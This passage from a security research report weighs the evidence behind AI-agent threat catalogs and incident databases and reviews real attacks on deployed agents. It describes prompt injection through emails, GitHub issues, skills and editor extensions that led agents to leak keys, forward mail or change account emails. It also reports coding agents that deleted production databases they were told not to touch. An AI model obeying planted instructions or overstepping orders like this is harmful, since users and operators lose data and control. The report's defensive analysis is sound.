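|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Agent framework | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

These are counts of vulnerabilities, and neither an advisory nor a CVE number is by itself evidence of an attack. The counts also make a developer who publishes an advisory for every fixed flaw look worse than one who fixes flaws quietly, and they tend to be higher for popular projects, which attract more researchers.

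The breach reports are stronger evidence and include real supply-chain compromises with many potential victims. However, the new edition lists them alongside flaws that only researchers are known to have exploited and at least one case with no attacker, in which a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database it had been told not to touch. Help Net Security explains that OWASP included that case because the permissions that let an agent do damage by accident are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. That is a good reason to restrict the permissions, but it isn't evidence of how often attackers try to exploit them.

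The 2026 edition is much better than a list of plausible threats because readers can now trace a category to a specific flaw or event. Anyone using it for a threat model still has to sort those references by evidence level.

### Two catalogs built from the design of agents

MAESTRO and Microsoft's taxonomy derive possible threats from how agents are built. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in February 2025. Its creator, Ken Huang, argued that older methods such as STRIDE left out threats particular to agents. Huang also contributed to OWASP's list, so MAESTRO and that list are not fully independent. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model, through data, agent frameworks and infrastructure, to the wider environment in which agents interact. Each layer has its own list of threats, and a separate list covers attacks that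 cross layers.

MAESTRO includes threats that are plausible for a given layer, even if no incident or experiment supports them. Teams need evidence later, when they have to estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat for their own system, and a team with no records to consult would have to guess.

Microsoft's AI red team published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The team drew on its tests of Microsoft's own agents, then refined the list with other groups in the company and outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and "novel" failures, which are new with agents, from those already seen in other AI systems. "Novel" refers to the kind of system in which a failure can occur, not to whether the red team was the first to see an attacker cause it.

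The taxonomy includes one worked case, an attack on the memory of an email assistant. An email with planted instructions led the assistant to store a false rule and later forward internal messages to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 40% of trials, and in more than 80% after the researchers made a small design change that encouraged the assistant to consult its memory before replying. This is solid evidence that the technique works, which makes it a demonstrated threat by this report's levels. Other failure modes have only a description and an example, and the taxonomy doesn't grade them by whether attackers have used them.

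### What researchers have tested

Some documented threats have not even been demonstrated. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 survey of 66 studies from 2022 to 2026, separates the threats that researchers have documented from those they have tried on a working agent. It groups the threats into 32 families and records the part of the system each one affects, the trust boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent system researchers have tested it on. For example, poisoning a memory that several agents share affects memory, crosses the boundary between agents, and violates the integrity of the agents' knowledge.

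They then looked closely at the studies that carried out an attack and released code, data or other material for inspection. There were 22:

| Studies with public materials | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks on a single agent | 16 |
| Attacks on several cooperating agents | 6 |
| Total | 22 |
| Of these, studies that also tested a defense | 7 |

The experiments focused on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Fewer dealt with human oversight, weaknesses in governance, or compromises that persist across sessions. The survey also examined 11 benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing systems), 10 of which targeted single agents. Most of the benchmarks came from the same studies, so they add little independent evidence.

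Baek and colleagues warn that these gaps describe the experiments they selected, not the whole field, because they excluded experiments without public materials. Within that limit, the survey suggests that experimental support varies across OWASP's categories. It is stronger for goal hijack and tool misuse, which researchers have tested repeatedly, than for human-agent trust exploitation.

The survey also questions what a successful experiment establishes, because many studies report an attack success rate but count different things as success. In one benchmark, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task in a simulated mailbox or bank. In another study, it succeeds if intercepted messages between agents make them change their answers to multiple-choice questions. Baek and colleagues propose distinguishing three outcomes: the model's response changes, the agent's plan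 or action changes, or something outside the agent verifiably changes. Only the third resembles what an incident investigator would look for. A threat model that cites a 70% success rate needs to specify which of these outcomes was counted.

### Checklists and rankings

The best defense of catalogs that include untested threats is that they are meant to be complete. A designer uses a catalog to avoid overlooking something. Considering and dismissing an unlikely entry takes only a few minutes, while a missing entry can do much more harm. Suppose the company with the coding agent adds a second agent that reviews and approves the first one's changes. OWASP's seventh category would prompt somebody to ask how the reviewer verifies that a message came from the first agent. The company can easily ask this while designing the system, whether or not anyone has ever forged such a message.

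This defense works for MAESTRO, which leaves likelihood to the user, and for Microsoft's taxonomy, but it works less well for a "Top 10". Limiting a list to ten entries means selecting the threats that matter most, and readers will take the numbering as an order of priority whatever the editors intended. Completeness also becomes a burden once a company has to act on the entries. Considering a threat takes minutes, but building and maintaining safeguards against it can take months, so the team needs to know which threats attackers use.

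A catalog can serve both purposes if it keeps the full list and shows the evidence for each entry. ATLAS already does this, and its website lets users filter techniques by maturity. OWASP could add a similar grade to its ten categories, or better, to the specific attacks within each one. Such grades would still not account for undisclosed attacks, a limitation ATT&CK shares.

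## What records exist of real compromises of AI agents?

The evidence grades in a catalog such as ATLAS depend on records of real attacks. Several public databases collect AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the largest have thousands of entries, but most entries describe something other than a compromised agent, such as an accident, a software flaw, a laboratory attack or a crime that someone committed with AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is smaller but separates these categories better. It contains 487 public records about agents, of which 110 involve attacks or misuse outside the laboratory.

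### Databases of harm

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as well as harms. Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors group the reports about one event into a single entry. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of those submissions, and most contributors forward articles they happen to read. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries from May to July, and the database's entry numbers have since passed 1,700.

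An entry must involve a harm or near miss, which excludes most vulnerabilities reported on their own, but it doesn't have to involve an attacker. When MIT sorted the entries by type of risk, the largest group was "malicious actors", which covers people who use AI for disinformation, fraud or cyberattacks. MIT puts attacks on AI systems in a separate group, privacy and security.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a largely automated monitor of AI events in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events, and language models sort the AI-related ones into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. An event's final label depends on how the models classify its individual articles, so an incident covered by three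 articles is labeled a hazard if the models classify two of them as hazards. The OECD does not verify the articles.

In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so 37% of its entries recorded no actual harm. By late September the OECD's combined total was about 17,991.

Many of the monitor's incidents had no attacker. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental-management platform. Another entry, *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), reports that a security company found hundreds of AI servers and databases exposing private data online.

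Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Risks Count?* how much these totals shrink after checking. They combined the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, screened the OECD entries for actual harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The OECD monitor contributed 6,129 of them, about a third of the number listed on its website that month.

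### Vulnerability lists and mixed collections

The AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions about flaws in AI models and datasets. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site. The database focuses on problems that arise during development and does not cover systems in operation, where an attacker would encounter an agent. Its reports also need not involve an attacker. For example, one from 2025 describes a model that rated the same neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named.

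MITRE also has a site for sharing AI incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues list it among earlier efforts that cover AI systems in general but not the specifics of agents.

The largest collection devoted to AI security is Guilherme Jr's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026). Guilherme Jr announced 7,725 "real-world and research incidents" in June 2026. An entry can be a real attack, a published vulnerability, an attack that researchers demonstrated, or a red-team finding. Scripts collect the entries from other databases, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, ATLAS and public lists of CVEs. They also add one entry for each test in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. These entries describe attacks that garak can attempt, which may never have happened in a real incident.

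The scripts merge entries that share a CVE number, a source identifier or a web address, or that have similar titles and dates. This removes many duplicates, but it can also combine the announcement of a flaw with a later attack that exploited it. Kumar and colleagues keep the two separate when the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

Guilherme Jr gives each entry a category, such as "real-world" or "vulnerability-disclosure", and a label for how carefully anyone has checked it. These filters make the index useful for finding cases, but the total number of entries is weak evidence of how often attackers compromise agents.

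| Source | What an entry describes | Who enters it | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near miss | Volunteers and editors | 1,460 incidents, spring 2026 | Flaws that harmed nobody |
| OECD monitor | A news event with actual or plausible harm | Software that sorts news | 17,991 incidents and hazards, September 2026 | Events that news outlets did not cover |
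| AI Vulnerability Database | A flaw, or a report of one | Outside contributors | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Systems in operation |
| Guilherme Jr's index | An attack, flaw, research result or test | Scripts, with some manual additions | 7,725 entries, June 2026 | Anything without a public link |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or flaw involving an agent | A curator and a second reviewer | 487 records, September 2026 | Anything without a retrievable source |

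### Separating attacks from everything else

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including CVE lists, court records and security blogs. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record must include a sentence quoted from a source the team retrieved. The team sorted the records by how the event became public and noted separately whether anyone suffered real consequences.

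| How the event became public | Records | Share | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 23% | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 19% | 87 |
| Disclosed vulnerability | 199 | 41% | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 18% | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 100% | 184 |

Vulnerabilities and research demonstrations make up almost 60% of the registry's 487 entries but only five of its 184 cases of real harm. A count of 487 "agent incidents" therefore consists mostly of entries that involved no real harm.

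The Agent Incident Registry's 110 cases in the wild include misuse as well as compromised agents. A criminal who directs an agent against somebody else's network would count as misuse. The registry also covers robots and self-driving vehicles. Of the records on generative AI systems in which the agent itself took the harmful action, 56 come from the wild, and 44 of those involve real harm. Those 44 include both agents that attackers took over and agents that attackers used as tools, so the number of publicly documented, harmful compromises is probably in the tens. The number of victims could be much larger, because a single record can cover a whole campaign.

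The total also depends on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative agents that took an action, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Without them, the share of records with real harm would rise from 24% to 31%, which would make agents look more dangerous.

Some cases are hard to classify even with careful labels. Like ATLAS, Kumar and colleagues treat the poisoned OpenClaw skill as research, but they count its harm as real because the 16 users had not agreed to take part. They classify EchoLeak as demonstrated, although the paper they cite for it has "real-world" in its title.

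Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. Their second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so they could not measure how often two people would agree independently.

A separate list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), covers reported attacks in which attackers used AI or credibly seemed to. It had 289 such attacks by November 17, 2026. It would include the compromise of an AI agent only if the attacker had used AI too.

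### One attack in two databases

In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to change the email addresses linked to them. The assistant could act on accounts as well as answer questions, so this was a successful attack on an agent. Meta said it had resolved the problem and was securing the affected accounts (Krebs on Security, 2026).

The table compares the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* with the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) and shows how Allmendinger and colleagues later coded the event.

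| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | One, with two news reports | One | One |
| Date | May 31 (approximate) | June 1 | April 17 |
| Description | Alleged use of the chatbot to take over accounts | A "malfunction in its security logic" | AI security vulnerabilities and attacks |

Adding the two databases together counts this attack twice. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) put the number of affected accounts in the tens of thousands, but neither entry reflects that scale. The OECD total could also grow without another attack, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Cawley's article, for example, appeared on June 8, a week after the monitor's entry.

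The labels differ more than the counts. The OECD's explanation calls the case a "malfunction", which suggests that the assistant broke by itself, so a researcher who searched the OECD's explanations for attacks could miss it. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers, Meta and Instagram as deployers of the system. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta as the deployer, because the hackers exploited a system that Meta was running.

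Even the date assigned to an incident affects what a study finds. Allmendinger and colleagues compare each incident with the company's next securities filing. They date the attack to April 17, when the harm began, so the next filing is Meta's of April 30, which expanded a warning about AI security but did not mention the attack. The date in the AI Incident Database is a month after that filing, so a study using it would have examined a later filing. Across all their incidents, their main results held under either way of dating.

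### What never reaches a database

Before an incident appears in a public database, someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and disclose it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and accept it as relevant. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes these steps as a series of filters and argues that sudden, dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking consumers passes them most easily. The Instagram attack fits that description, since the targets included the Obama White House account. A small company whose coding agent leaked a cloud key might see only the use of a valid key in its logs and never connect the theft to the agent.

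The framework also argues that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is fair for harm in general, but the total is not a lower bound for attacks, because it also includes accidents and research findings.

Companies seldom report their own incidents. They had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 cases that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with US securities filings. Companies' internal records may be far larger than anything public. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most with no known real-world harm.

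### When does the law require a report?

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The article therefore doesn't require providers to report a compromise that has none of these effects, or a flaw like EchoLeak.

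Pustozerova and colleagues give August 2, 2026, as the date from which Article 73's reporting duty applies. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. The chapter with these requirements also contains the test for which systems are high-risk and the rules on keeping logs, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect until the later dates.

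Article 73 would probably never cover the coding agent from the earlier example, because software development isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Screening job applicants is on the list, but if an intruder took over a screening agent and the company noticed before anyone suffered harm, Article 73 would not require the provider to report it.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it considers a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice sets out the details. However, a model's developer may never learn that a customer's agent gave away a key.

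Data protection law comes closer to covering the compromise itself. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company would probably have to report a thief using the coding agent's key to copy customer records, but probably not a stolen key that it canceled before anyone used it.

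Engineers looking for examples of compromised agents would get little from US securities filings or EU serious-incident reports. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but these public filings usually describe risks in general terms. EU serious-incident reports contain more detail about the event, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that they go to authorities and not to the public.

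### Recording an incident as a sequence of steps

A single input and output may be enough to explain an ordinary AI system's failure, but an agent's failure can develop over many steps that each look normal. Suppose a customer's bug report contains planted instructions. A coding agent reads it on Monday and saves a misleading note to its memory. On Thursday, the agent reads the note during another task and sends its cloud key to a stranger. If the incident report contains only "the agent leaked a key," another company can't tell whether to change its bug tracker, its agent's memory or the permissions on its key.

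For the paper by Pustozerova and colleagues, 23 experts from universities and industry gave their views on what such reports need, which led to a preliminary list of 17 elements. The table shows how the main elements would help in the example.

| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The agent's full context, including where outside text came from | Which text contained the planted instructions |
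| Everything the agent read from and wrote to memory | When the false note arrived and which tasks used it |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and the response | Whether a tool was malicious or the agent misused a sound one |
| The chain of delegation and the identity behind each call | Who started the task and whose permissions the agent used |
| The autonomy the agent had in practice | Whether a person approved the step that sent the key |

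Several elements cover both how the agent was designed and what happened in the incident. An agent may have 20 tools but use only two during the incident. Its designers may have required human approval for some actions, but the user may have turned that off. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

The company has to collect most of this information while the agent is running, since altered context may disappear when the task ends. The log also has to show what each action meant, because an entry showing that an agent pressed "approve" is much more useful than one showing that it clicked on a certain part of a web page. When several agents work together, investigators also need the messages between them, because a failure can come from their interaction even if every agent worked as designed.

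*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what developers should keep for investigators. Its framework focuses on incidents other than security breaches. Pustozerova and colleagues build partly on this work and add memory reads and writes, delegation, trust boundaries and communication between agents, which help investigators trace where an attacker got in.

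Public records fall far short of this standard. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the agent's level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked.

### Could detailed reports help attackers?

A full record of an agent's work may contain trade secrets and personal data. The 17 elements include authentication tokens, which could give a thief access to other systems. The experts also warned that someone might attack a company that has to report incidents just to make it reveal confidential information. Publishing only combined statistics would not fully prevent this, because an attacker could submit invented reports and use the published totals to work out what happened to a competitor.

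Attackers could also manipulate the reporting process. Someone who knows which fields a report must contain could design an attack that leaves no trace in them, and a compromised agent could alter its own logs.

Pustozerova and colleagues answer that a company can keep much more evidence than it discloses. The level of detail could depend on whether a report is for the public, for experts who want to reproduce the incident, or for a court. They suggest that standardized reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough to include several incidents each, as VERIS does for ordinary breaches. They also say logs should be hard to alter without detection. They cite EU aviation law, which makes reporting mandatory, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects those who report from punishment. They leave open how much companies should disclose and how to ensure that reports are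 complete.

This answer addresses leaks better than manipulation, and it makes threat modeling harder. Broad categories protect the reporting company by removing the sequence of steps that the experts wanted to preserve. A regulator or court could follow the planted instructions from the bug report through the agent's memory to the stolen key, but another company with a similar coding agent might learn only that the incident involved memory and stolen credentials.

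## How have attackers got into deployed agents?

Most attackers in confirmed cases got in through the software around the model: the packages an agent is built from, the add-ons it loads, and the keys its developers use to publish updates. Attacks that reach the model through planted text are rarer in the record and harder to confirm. The most reliable accounts come from the companies whose software was altered and the registries that distributed it. These accounts sometimes contradict news reports.

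### A poisoned package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program call many language models through one interface. Several agent frameworks depend on it, so developers can install it without choosing it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the addition as a credential stealer, a program that searches a computer for secrets and sends them to the attacker. It looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which open remote machines), database passwords and anything stored in environment variables. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many businesses run their applications.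 Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), a notice on a security mailing list, also mentions a backdoor.

People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or installed other software that installed LiteLLM this way. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were safe, because the image specified exact versions of everything it contained.

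Accounts differ on how long the altered versions of LiteLLM were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM reports that they were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and over 119,000 downloads. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of over 40,000 downloads, and Help Net Security gives nearly 47,000. PyPI's figures are the most trustworthy because it runs the registry and removed the files. It received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have been over.

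The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, however, because automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day, and PyPI's figure doesn't separate their downloads from people's. PyPI compared the figure with LiteLLM's normal traffic and estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest.

This attack was successful by the evidence levels used here. The attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process, and PyPI confirms that the malware ran on installation. But neither LiteLLM nor PyPI identifies an agent that behaved differently as a result. The malware stole secrets from the computer and would have done so whether or not the computer was running an agent.

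### Stolen publishing tokens

The attackers could publish as LiteLLM because they had stolen its publishing token, a secret that lets an automated system upload new releases. They apparently got it through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three causes. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, long-lived release credentials were stored there, and the build fetched Trivy without specifying a version. The missing version exposed LiteLLM to any compromised release of Trivy, and many LiteLLM users were exposed to LiteLLM's releases in the same way.

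Attackers had compromised Trivy itself using a stolen token. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, they began in late February by exploiting a misconfigured workflow on GitHub, the site that hosts Trivy's code. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to altered code, so companies that had changed nothing began running the malware. It ran before the real scan, which then produced the usual results.

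The bot hackerbot-claw was real, but it belongs to an earlier stage of the attack than Help Net Security reports. In that account, anyone who updated LiteLLM also received "an autonomous attack bot named hackerbot-claw". *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory dated March 1, three weeks before the LiteLLM release, describes hackerbot-claw as a campaign that scanned public code repositories for insecure workflows and exploited them. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* connects the bot to Trivy. On February 28, Aqua's service account created branches with the same emoji name that the bot used elsewhere, which suggests that the bot's operator had the account's credentials.

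PyPI and LiteLLM, by contrast, both describe the package's contents as credential-stealing malware, and neither mentions a bot. The malware in the Trivy release carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua Security finds attribution to the group plausible because the methods match, but warns that the label could be a false flag. A threat model that copied the press version would list a self-directing bot delivered to users through a Python package. The advisories support only a more familiar entry, a stolen token used to distribute credential-stealing malware.

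### A counterfeit email tool

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. In September 2025, an impostor published postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The package was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package, and that the impostor published 15 versions to build trust before adding a backdoor that copied emails to an outside server. Postmark's systems were unaffected.

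The attack through the rogue postmark-mcp package may have taken only two days, despite involving fifteen versions. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates the first upload to September 15 and the backdoored version to September 17. The attacker obtained whatever the users' agents sent, which could include password-reset links.

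Koi Security, which discovered the backdoor, put compromised installations at 1,500 a week. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those downloads were probably of the clean versions, and automated scanners also download new packages, so the number of people who had email stolen is unknown. The attack still counts as successful because Postmark says the package stole users' emails.

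Such a backdoor can leak more from an assistant than from an ordinary program, because an assistant may write to anyone about anything, whereas an online shop that sent its receipts through the same package would leak only those. Koi argues that agents make the backdoor more dangerous for a different reason, which is that an assistant uses the tool hundreds of times and sees only that each message went out. But the shop's leak would be just as hard to notice.

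### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are written instructions for the agent, often with scripts for it to run. Most users get them from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there, and a skill needed only one instruction file.

Koi began auditing the marketplace in late January 2026 and disclosed a campaign it called ClawHavoc on February 1. Counts of malicious skills vary with the date and with what each company considered malicious:

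| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Bitdefender | Not given as a number | First few weeks of skills | About 17% |
| Snyk | 76 | 3,984 | 2% |

The first row comes from *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which adds that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. The security research group Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate, and *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk's. The Chinese security company Antiy had the largest total, having attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to only 12 accounts by February 5. One of those accounts had published 677. A few busy accounts can therefore greatly change the share of malicious skills, and the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

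Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. The skills installed programs that stole saved browser passwords, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys for language models. 86.3% of them claimed to need another program first, and that program was the malware. Almost none used prompt injection. Two accounts had published 81% of the sample.

That last finding depends on a judgment about who reads the instructions. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* says the skills trick users with "ClickFix"-style social engineering, in which a person runs something harmful because a page presents it as a necessary step. Guo and colleagues count these skills as fake dependencies, but elsewhere they use one as their example of an old phishing trick aimed at an agent, which reads that a program is required and installs it. The attack is an ordinary Trojan horse if the user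 installs the program and prompt injection if the agent does. The skill is the same in both cases, so a collection of skills can't show how often each one happened.

Two other results from the study suggest that attackers had little reason to try anything more elaborate. Guo and colleagues used an automated process to generate thousands of malicious skills, then ran them in an isolated environment with a real coding agent. The intended behavior occurred in 94.5% of the skills that relied on malicious code but only 75.8% of those that relied on prompt injection, though a patient attacker might do better than the automated process. The researchers also compared 12 detection tools. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, ranked near the bottom on the full collection but first on the real skills alone, presumably because so many of the real ones delivered conventional malware.

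A few of the 703 used a new approach and attacked the agent's identity, its sessions or the order of priority among its instructions rather than the computer. Guo and colleagues treat these as rare outliers. Of everything in the sample, an antivirus program is least likely to catch them.

ClawHavoc was at least a large-scale attempted attack. It almost certainly had victims, but none of these counts measures them. The attackers inflated their skills' download numbers to make the skills look popular, so those numbers can't show how many victims there were.

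### Exposed agent software

Some attackers look for agent software left open to the internet. Langflow and Flowise are open-source tools for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, and they usually run as web servers. In May 2025, CISA added a Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let anyone who could reach an unpatched server run code on it without logging in. The next month, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using it to install Flodrix, malware that uses the server in attacks meant to overload websites. In April 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported attacks on a Flowise flaw, CVE-2025-59528.

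These reports put both products at the attempted level or above, though they name no victims. The flaws were of an old kind that lets strangers run code on a server, and they would be just as dangerous on a server that had nothing to do with agents. Attackers who install Flodrix want the machine's internet connection. An intruder who searched the server first could also find the keys to models and databases, which servers used for building agents usually hold.

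### Text planted for a coding agent: Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file an issue, and the second agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that this created a prompt injection vulnerability, since an issue's title could contain instructions for the agent. The agent's permissions were narrow, but it shared a storage area with the system that built Cline's releases, and an attacker could have used that to reach the tokens for publishing them.

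Security researcher Adnan Khan writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that he reported the problem to Cline on January 1 and got no answer to several messages. He published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

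On February 17, somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, explains that the only change made the package install OpenClaw as well. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the advisory rates the severity low. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data.

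The harm was small because of what the intruder chose to publish. With the same token, the intruder could have sent a credential stealer like the one in the LiteLLM case to everyone who installed the program that morning. A package security company quoted in the database entry said the program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week.

Security writers often cite Cline as the case in which prompt injection led to a real supply-chain compromise. The compromise certainly happened, but prompt injection is only its probable cause. Khan tested the method on his own copy of the repository, and it worked. He also found failed Cline builds between January 31 and February 3 with a distinctive trace of a tool he had published for tampering with shared build storage, so somebody had probably tampered with Cline's. He calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether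 the intruder used it, or whether the intruder was a criminal or another researcher. His conclusion presents the case as an in-the-wild example, which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. The AI Incident Database entry uses the word "reportedly". None of these accounts reproduces an issue that started the attack, but someone with access to the agent's logs could look for one.

Cline and Aqua made the same mistake, which had nothing to do with AI. Each learned of a problem, replaced what it believed were all the affected credentials, and was attacked days or weeks later with a token it had missed.

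### Other planted text

Hackerbot-claw also tried prompt injection. Orca Security lists the repositories that the campaign targeted in late February and early March 2026. On February 28, hackerbot-claw planted text for a Claude-based workflow in a project called ambient-code, where the attempt was detected and blocked. Against Microsoft and Datadog, it hid commands in branch and file names, which ordinary automation can run by mistake. According to StepSecurity, all the attacks tried to deliver the same payload and differed only in how they got it to run. The campaign had seven known major targets, so one blocked attempt proves little about prompt injection in general. But the attacker used prompt injection as one option among several, and the attacks that succeeded used conventional techniques.

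In a second case from the Trivy compromise, someone published altered versions of Trivy's code editor extension that instructed any AI agent on the developer's computer to gather information and upload it to a new repository. Stéphane Robert writes on his blog that the exposure lasted about 34 hours and that no public repository with the expected name exists. This suggests that the attack failed, although the repository could be private or have been deleted. The failed July 2025 change to Amazon's coding assistant, mentioned earlier, was similar, with instructions to delete files and cloud resources.

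In both cases the attacker had already got altered code into a product that developers trusted, and could have included ordinary malware. One advantage of instructing the victim's own agent instead is that a scanner looking for malicious code finds only written instructions. But the attack works only if the developer has a suitable agent and the agent follows the instructions.

Hackers had more success addressing an agent directly, as in the Instagram takeovers described earlier. Those takeovers are the best confirmed case in which words alone were enough. These few incidents can't show how often attackers plant text on the open web.

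### Well-known demonstrations

Some of the most famous findings about agents are demonstrations with no known victim, including EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email that would make Copilot leak information from an employee's files when Copilot later read it while answering the employee's question. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and reported that no customers had been affected. That is better evidence than an absence of news, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, but it is also the vendor's own assurance.

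*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) collects findings from July 2026 by four teams that, according to its headline, "broke AI agents four ways in ten days". All four were teams of researchers. One team, at the company Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. It found that any other browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, making it read the user's email, documents and calendar. This would happen silently if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

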